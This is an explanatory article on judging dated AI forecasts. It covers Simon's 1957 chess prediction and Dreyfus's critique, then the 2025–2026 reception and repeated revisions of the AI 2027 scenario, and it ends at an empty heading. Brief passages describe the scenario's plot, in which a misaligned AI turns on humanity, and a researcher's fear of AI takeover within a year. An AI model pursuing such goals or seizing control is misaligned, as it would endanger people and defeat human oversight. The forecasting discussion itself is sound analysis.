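# Judging AI forecasts after the fact: claims of vindication and the problem of timing

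## How a dated AI forecast comes to be judged

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have predicted dates for its future achievements for almost as long as the field has existed. Such a forecast names an event, such as a computer winning the world chess championship, and a time by which it will have happened. When that time arrives or draws near, supporters and critics judge the forecast, and some of them claim that events have proved them right. Judging is difficult because people disagree about whether the event took place, and the forecaster may have had a range of years in mind. A critic who rightly doubted the date may also have been further from the truth overall than the forecaster. The oldest well-documented case has all of these difficulties and lasted forty years.

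### The chess prediction of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who had taken up computing, gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He wrote it with Allen Newell, with whom he was building some of the first AI programs, and they published it early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *Heuristic Problem Solving* made four predictions for the next ten years. It predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. It also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative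 statements about such programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions with much of the argument around them.

The predictions rested on a handful of working programs. The Logic Theorist, which the two men had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs in symbolic logic. Another program designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, and several played chess at a basic level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". He gave no probability for any of the predictions and no range around the ten years.

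Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom the RAND Corporation had hired as a consultant to assess this research, answered eight years later in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). RAND released the report over the objections of Newell and Simon, according to Brey (2001). Dreyfus quoted the four predictions and granted that it was "too early to definitively test these claims", but compared them with progress to date. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and nobody had improved it since. Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play "even amateur chess", and the predicted championship was two years away. He also found a shorter forecast that had already expired. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting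 theorems in number theory within three years. According to Dreyfus, 1963 passed without any such theorems.

Dreyfus drew a much larger conclusion from this slow progress: significant advances would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example. He argued that good human players sense promising areas of the board at the fringe of awareness, separate the essential from the accidental and tolerate ambiguity, and that nobody can program a digital computer to do these things. A machine also cannot play chess by checking every continuation, because there are too many.

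Within about a year Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, had written Mac Hack, a much better chess program. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, arranged for Dreyfus to play it in 1967, and Dreyfus lost. Papert (1968) called the result a rout in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Simon, who watched, remembered the game more kindly as "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", according to *MacHack Attack*, a short history of the program by billwall. By the end of that year, when Simon's decade had just run out, Mac Hack had a US Chess Federation rating of 1493, which was near the average of around 1500 and respectable for an amateur, but far below championship level.

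A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves of the game, with Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had predicted nothing. He was right about the wording, and later retellings have misrepresented him more seriously. One, by billwall, has him asserting that no program could beat a ten-year-old, which he did not write. Papert instead challenged Dreyfus's larger claim. He argued that if Mac Hack counted as a "significant" development, Dreyfus's way of finding the limits of computers had already misled him once. If only a champion would count, Dreyfus was merely denying that machines would be superhuman, and his charge that AI researchers were deluding themselves about ordinary competence failed.

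Dreyfus still used the missed date in his argument. In a 1972 book, he observed that the ten years were well past and that the computer was at best a class C amateur, and he invited anyone who accepted empirical evidence to look at the predictions and the results. In January 1972, the science writer Martin Gardner reviewed Dreyfus's argument in *Can Computers Ever Learn How to Be People?* and reported that Dreyfus was convinced no digital computer would ever play grandmaster chess (Gardner, 1972).

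On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* is about this match. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote that he had expected Kasparov to win quite easily. After the match he thought the human's defeat inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007".

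Simon was defending his predictions even before the match. In an interview with Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, he maintained that the other three had come true within the ten years, apart from a quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. On chess he admitted to being "off by a factor of four", saying it would take 40 years and not 10. This second forecast was very good, since forty years from the lecture is 1997. His "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected the excitement of the field to bring a huge increase in work on computer chess, and the increase never came. In a later exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position.

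### What a date in a forecast means

Simon named a single number of years. A properly stated forecast of a date spreads probability over many years and leaves some for the possibility that the event never happens. The event is the *milestone*, and a forecaster's view of when it will happen is a *timeline*. Suppose someone has the following timeline for a milestone.

| When the milestone is reached | Probability | Running total |
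|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2040, spread evenly | 30% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The most likely year, the *mode*, is 2027. The *median*, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. If asked for a single year, the forecaster could honestly give either. If 2027 ends without the milestone, that is an outcome the forecaster thought 80% likely. It doesn't refute the forecast, but it is some evidence against it, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

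Real surveys work in much the same way. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers to give the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI reaching each of 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the answers in 2023. The typical median for an AI that could write a high-school history essay was 2023, and he judged that this milestone had arrived on time. Of the other milestones he could score, six came before the median date, and six came after it or were overdue. Good medians should produce roughly this split, because a milestone is as likely to come before its median date as after it. Only one result fell outside the range that the researchers had called 90% likely. AI had not yet beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which the researchers had been nearly sure it would do by then.

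The wording of a milestone can move its forecast date by decades. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. She also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which she regarded as the same question, and the median answer was 2138.

*Resolution* means settling whether a forecast was true or false under criteria fixed beforehand. Simon and Newell fixed very few. Their one explicit condition, about the rules of competition, did not cover the specially arranged match in which a machine beat the champion in 1997. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to a mailing list that October, argued that the prize was still unclaimed. In Crocker's view, IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat one man, and the machine would probably not have survived the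 preliminary rounds of a real championship. Most people have counted the match, but the objection is a fair reading of the words "world's chess champion", and only criteria written in 1957 could have ruled it out. Modern milestones can also be hard to resolve. Alexander called his own grading hard and subjective. For example, one of his tables lists human-level transcription of speech as achieved in 2022, and another lists it as still to come.

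A *scenario* is a detailed story of one possible future, which its authors may or may not consider the most likely. Readers often mistake it for a forecast. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario with a year in its title. The title alone doesn't show whether that year is its authors' mode, their median, or neither, so readers have to look for those estimates to learn what the authors thought probable.

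### Wrong, late and not yet due

A forecast is *not yet due* while its date is still in the future. An observer can still report that progress looks slow, as Dreyfus did in 1965, and check any *interim predictions*, which are claims about earlier dates. By 1965 Gelernter's three-year forecast had come due but Simon's had not, as Dreyfus acknowledged before grading Simon's forecast.

A forecast is *late* if the milestone arrives after the date the forecaster gave. The harsher verdict, *wrong*, applies if the agreed criteria settle the forecast as false, or if the forecaster gave almost no probability to what happened. A dated forecast can be both, because it includes a claim about what will happen and a claim about when. Simon's chess prediction was wrong about the date because "within ten years" became false on 15 November 1967, and nothing that happened later could change that. It was also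 late, since a digital computer did take the title about three decades after that deadline.

If the milestone comes in 2032, five years after the mode and two after the median, the imaginary forecaster in the table will not have been wrong, because the forecast gave a 45% probability to the milestone coming after 2030 or never. Simon made no such allowance. His "factor of four" compares the forty years it took with the ten he predicted, which makes the miss sound modest, while a critic would describe the same error as the machine arriving some thirty years past the deadline. *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, an obituary by a former colleague (Gobet, 2001), seems to mix the two measures, reporting that Simon felt vindicated because "30 years rather than 10" was a small error factor.

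### Three questions that people run together

Judging an old forecast involves three questions: whether the event happened on time, whether the forecast was reasonable when its author made it, and whether the critic's rival view was any better. People who argue over old forecasts tend to treat an answer to one of these as an answer to all three, but in the 1957 case the answers differ.

The chess prediction did not come true on time. Simon's claim that the others succeeded depends on softer wording than he first used. In 1957 he predicted music in which critics would find "considerable aesthetic value". By 1994 he remembered predicting music "of aesthetic interest", and he considered the prediction fulfilled because several professional musicians found two computer compositions interesting when he played them without identifying them. But his 1957 lecture had already mentioned a competent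 judge who found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting", so by the later standard the prediction had come true before he made it.

It is no clearer whether the prediction about a theorem came true. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had hailed a computer's short proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus pointed out that the proof goes back to Pappus, around AD 300, and Papert added that Marvin Minsky's rules had yielded it when worked through by hand, before anyone had written the program. SAM, a 1960s program that solved an open problem in lattice theory, is a stronger candidate for fulfilling the prediction, but a mathematician was guiding it.

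Whether the forecast was reasonable depends on what people knew in 1957, since luck can affect whether a forecast comes true. Opinion at the time was divided. A Russian cyberneticist whom Dreyfus cites thought ten years was a conservative estimate. A colleague whose memoir appears in Chessprogramming's *Herbert Simon* recalled laughing, because he "knew too much about chess". Newell had written in 1955 that the mechanisms he was proposing for chess were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. Given that uncertainty, and the rudimentary chess that machines then played, a flat "will" was overconfident. The excuse that too few people worked on the problem does not change this, because a forecaster who is relying on many more people joining the work should say so, and the only condition Simon attached concerned the rules of the competition.

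Dreyfus held two separate opinions. He thought progress would be slower than the pioneers expected, and he was right, earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. He also thought digital computers could never achieve the pioneers' goals, and he was wrong about chess. The lack of a computer champion by 1967 was good evidence for the first opinion but very weak evidence for the second, because someone who expected a computer champion in forty years would also have expected none by 1967. Papert pointed out this gap in the argument in 1968, complaining that Dreyfus judged all possible digital computers by the small machines of his day and never asked what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, compared with about 10 for Mac Hack.

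Dreyfus can fairly claim some support from the way Deep Blue won. Simon had hoped that programs would reach the top by searching selectively, as people do, and Gobet remembers Simon's disappointment that the machine relied mostly on brute force. But in print that summer, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued that doubling Deep Blue's speed since the previous year's match had let it look ahead only a fraction of a move further, so most of its improvement must have come from added chess knowledge. They conceded that its design did not imitate a human player and that it remained far behind people in recognising patterns. In 2007 Dreyfus said that he figured he had won and that the other side had given up. He had a case if he meant the attempt to reproduce human thought with rules of thumb, but the prediction about grandmaster chess had failed ten years before.

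## The reception of AI 2027, from April 2025 to November 2026

Dreyfus took eight years to answer Simon and Newell, but White House advisers declared only four months after AI 2027 was published that events had refuted predictions of its kind. The year 2027 was still more than a year away. By November 2026, its authors again expected much of what it describes to happen in 2027.

### The scenario and its authors

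*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems overtake humans. The authors called it their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy, while conceding that a story this concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". It has two endings, one in which the leading companies race on and one in which they slow down. The text drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

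In the story, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are unreliable in mid-2025 and improve gradually in 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up research further. *AI 2027* calls this loop an intelligence explosion. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten's post at the time of publication, AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by early 2028. China steals the leading American system, both countries cut corners on safety to outpace each other, and AI automates most of the economy by about 2029. An AI with the wrong goals could turn on humanity as early as 2030.

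Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had graded the 2016 survey of researchers and wrote up the scenario as a volunteer. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose reputation as a forecaster rested on an August 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In it he predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT. Some of his predictions were wrong, such as a wave of AI-written propaganda. OpenAI later hired him. He left in a public dispute in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first all-time in a forecasting programme run by RAND.

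On the day of publication, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

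The AI Futures Project later published a fuller record of its views in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It gives median forecasts for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Two versions of the group's statistical model gave 2027 and 2028 for an earlier milestone, a superhuman coder. Lifland put his own median for that milestone at 2030, partly in case the model was flawed, and added a year to reach AGI.

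Both men had changed their forecasts by much more than this in earlier years. Kokotajlo's median forecast was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 from the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in 2022. The shifts of two or three years that later made headlines around the world were small by comparison.

Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, recommended AI 2027 while warning that nobody can know the future. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview about competition with China. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, called it a "work of fiction".

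### GPT-5 and the White House, August 2025

The first wave of verdicts followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model felt like a PhD-level expert in every subject. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the author's own posting of an article for MIT Technology Review, reports that the launch had technical bugs, that OpenAI abruptly withdrew its older models and then brought them back, and that many users found the new model a step backward in daily use, although its benchmark scores were the best yet. By 25 August, Goldman (2025) was reporting in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that Altman no longer found the term "AGI" useful, though he had written in January about knowing how to build it.

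David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, posted on X on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the next day. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI may destroy humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. People still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the output. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Cowen liked GPT-5 but agreed that it counted against the more extreme scenarios,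 whether destructive or utopian.

Sacks described the market of August 2025 fairly, and his description is evidence against anyone who expected one company to have pulled far ahead of its rivals by then. But AI 2027 forecast much the same market for that summer, with a close race between useful but unreliable systems. It placed OpenBrain's competitors only three to nine months behind in late 2025, titled its chapter on mid-2025 "Stumbling Agents", and dated the intelligence explosion to 2027.

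Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". He did not say how soon "imminent" meant. A disappointing GPT-5 was good evidence for his view if the word meant within a few months, but most of the people he was criticising meant within a few years, and little of that time had passed. Kokotajlo told Obsolete that the two men's posts were "deranged and/or dishonest". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already warned, in his post *GPT-5* on thezvi, that the botched launch could give Washington a false impression that progress towards AGI had stalled.

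Careful forecasters also changed their estimates after GPT-5, though by much less. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress. Because it had not, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He now thought this would require a breakthrough well above the existing trend. Kokotajlo talked with Greenblatt that month, largely agreed, and moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029. Lifland had already moved his to 2033 in July, after the group corrected errors in its model and evidence emerged that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

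Obsolete interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety and found the same pattern. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the year, and none of the prominent ones had given up the underlying worry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that over the longer term, typical estimates had shrunk from many decades to between a few years and twenty years. Lengthening a timeline by a year or so is consistent with views like Russell's or Toner's, though a reader could fairly ask these people why dates had figured so prominently in their warnings.

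Supporters of the scenario also claimed success early. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from that autumn, called its predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and estimated that actual progress was about one month behind the scenario. The review acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. It could show only that the scenario had started well, because almost everything that made AI 2027 famous happens later in it.

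### "Around 2030"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now "a bit longer still". His usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland's median that month was 2035.

Krishnan objected to the title because the lead author was by then giving 2030 as his date. The complaint has some force, since far more people see a title than a note on medians, and at publication the clearest statement of the team's medians was in Alexander's blog post. On 22 November the authors added a paragraph to the scenario's opening page, explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later.

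Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the post on X as a concession. He reported that Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods", and he complained that national policy and much of the economy now rested on a fantasy. He also repeated his argument from the spring that doom in 2027 had "some very small probability" but that the future was vastly more likely not to go as described. AI 2027's authors could have accepted most of that, because any story with so many details is unlikely to come true in full. They disagreed with Marcus about how probable something broadly like it was, and a post about slower progress could change that probability but not settle the question.

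Marcus drew two firmer conclusions. The first, that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade, was just about right. The AI Futures Project counts "2030" with no month as the middle of that year, and a median there puts slightly less than half of the probability before the end of 2029. The second was that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and would not come during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Nothing Kokotajlo wrote supports this. A forecaster with a median in mid-2030 and a great deal of uncertainty still gives AGI a substantial chance of arriving before 2029. Marcus may have had good reasons of his own for ruling that out, but Kokotajlo's revision did not provide one, because it was a change of opinion about an event whose predicted date had not yet come.

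In a later essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argued that the short projections had been "widely off the mark" and had done harm. He thought people who wanted to slow AI down had only sped it up. Whether a forecast does harm is separate from whether it is accurate. A sound forecast can still have bad effects, for instance by helping AI companies raise money, as Marcus had suspected AI 2027 of doing from the start.

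### A delayed doomsday

The AI Futures Project published a new statistical model of AI progress at the turn of the year. In January 2026 the Guardian reported the results as a delay to the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's version of the story opens with an expert who has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to the story, Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and expected superintelligence in 2034.

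The story mentions that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but it measured the delay from the old mode to an output of the new model, which is a different kind of number. That output came from Lifland's settings, then the default on the project's website, but the coverage presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project listed similar errors in the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. In Romania, Antena 3 repeated the Guardian's account under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon").

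The actual medians had hardly moved since November. Kokotajlo's was now December 2030, perhaps half a year later than before, and Lifland's was January 2035, no later than before. Since publication, Kokotajlo's had moved back by roughly two and a half years and Lifland's by about four. The Guardian quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many people had pushed their timelines out over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were, and were coming to appreciate the "enormous inertia in the real world".

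Sacks had not softened his view either. On 22 January, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race with China. At that point AI 2027, its critics and the newspapers all agreed on where things were heading, but what came next was unexpected.

### The medians turn

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. It dealt mainly with the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, about 18 months earlier in each case. Their medians for AGI moved by a similar amount.

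Most of the reasons concerned one measurement. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group had assumed that this length doubled every 5.5 months. After METR revised its method and tested newer models, Kokotajlo cut the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

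The group also had evidence from the market. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. In *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay presenting the group's next publication, Alexander later credited AI 2027 with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. His claim concerned an interim prediction, and events as a whole were still moving more slowly than in the scenario. The group itself estimated their pace at about 65% of the scenario's speed in the spring and at 70 to 90% in August.

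The August revision was small but used a new method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies and when the speed-up would be large enough to make the human engineers dispensable. The simplest version of the calculation uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI was making coding 2 times as fast, the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

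All three inputs are uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average speed-up of 4 times, whereas a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR itself thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. After weighing the evidence, Kokotajlo put his median for the Automated Coder at November 2027, Lifland put his at January 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead put his at January 2029. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

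### The METR estimate and the return to 2027

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's current progress on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

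The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year had produced roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) highlights that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

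METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, "perhaps ≈80%", although other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. Staff told the evaluators that AI was mostly assisting human researchers and rarely making contributions of its own.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much"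 AI was helping. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team had some disagreements of its own.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. They had used METR's figures to estimate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which gives a rate of about 1.7 times the old one.

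Their own model's forecasts, less than three months old, had made this look unlikely. The model simulates many possible futures from a range of assumptions, and each author supplies a different range. Kokotajlo's assumptions produced the fastest futures, and even among those, fewer than 4% had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

A reading this unlikely under the model is a reason to doubt the model and to check the reading carefully. Lifland and his colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusions. The reading of 1.7 depends on a guess about AI's share and on using only Anthropic's models. With the figure for all developers, 1.4, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. Lifland and his colleagues named METR's report as the largest single influence on their new forecast, but they had also looked at Anthropic's data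 on how much of its research it had automated and at staff reports of their own productivity.

They then projected, in several ways, the date of a later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Among the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, the median date was February 2027. It was later when the futures also had to match a lower estimate for May 2026. Extending recent trends in straight lines mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, and a projection from staff-reported productivity gave mid-2028.

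All the authors concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately and substantially slowed AI development. They put the chance of AGI, as they defined it, arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The two best-known authors had changed their median forecasts.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
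| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

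The authors also calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was now five months ahead of the scenario. This is a single quantity, though it drives the scenario's plot. Their August comparison covered many quantities and found that events were running behind schedule.

The year 2027 has not begun. Readers who objected when Marcus treated Kokotajlo's "around 2030" as the scenario's official end should object equally when anyone treats the November forecast as its confirmation, because both are changes of mind by the same people about events still to come. The second also followed a model failure that they admitted. The condition about a slowdown will also matter in judging the forecast. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If the companies do so and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the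 forecast will not have failed, and people will argue over whether the slowdown was substantial enough to count.

### Replies to the new forecast

Mowshowitz accepted METR's findings and was puzzled that anyone found them startling. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying as much for months (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thought that people who now had to revise their views sharply had made a mistake earlier.

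thezvi did not fully accept AI 2027's timeline. On 18 November he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible. Small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when the crucial events happen, so he advised against any plan that fails if they come later, and any plan that works only if they do. In the same post he reported a more alarmed response from Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, who thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

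The technology writer Ramez Naam made the best-known case against a sudden explosion before METR's report came out, in a September guest post on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. He used OpenAI's data to argue that AI could automate only short stretches of the research process. He also expected each improvement in AI to speed up research by less than the one before, and further acceleration to require exponentially more computing power and money. He saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

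METR's findings bear most directly on that last point. Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at publicly released models could still see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He rejected that reading because of the scores of unreleased models. Naam's other arguments hold up better. METR's interviews suggest that AI mostly assists people and does not yet replace them, which fits his first point. On diminishing returns, METR saw no strong evidence of a limit in the next twelve months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but still doubt an explosion, because each unit of progress has been costing more than the last and new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

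The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He argues that AI went from poor to superhuman at competitive programming and well-defined mathematics within a few years because a computer can check the answers and the AI can practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research has the same properties. Smith, who set out both positions in November, considers it an open question whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. He also expects steady progress alone to make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years, so someone who doubts the explosion in AI 2027 may still expect much of what AI 2027 predicted would follow from it.

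## Establishing what was forecast

People who argued over AI 2027 were often judging different claims. Before deciding whether a forecast failed, a reader has to identify, from the forecaster's own words, the event, the date, the probability, any conditions, and the evidence that would settle the matter. Forecasters seldom supply all five. When any are missing, a reader can at best try each plausible reading and see whether the verdict changes.

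### The mode, the median and the model's date

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone the following chances.

| When the milestone is reached | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031 | 6% | 61% |
| Later, or never | 39% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. The running total is 47% at the end of 2029, and 2030 adds eight percentage points, so the total reaches 50% around the middle of May 2030.

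A reporter who writes down the mode, 2027, one year and the median, 2030, the next will believe that the forecaster has pushed the date back three years, although no probability in the table has changed. The mode is also easier to shift than the median. If the forecaster moved two percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2028, the mode would become 2028 and the median would not change.

A modeller can also get a date from a statistical model by setting every uncertain input to its median, but this date may differ from the median of all the dates the model can produce. For example, a milestone might require two steps, one after the other, each with an independent 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking four. The median for each step is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, and the median total is five years.

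### What the newspapers compared

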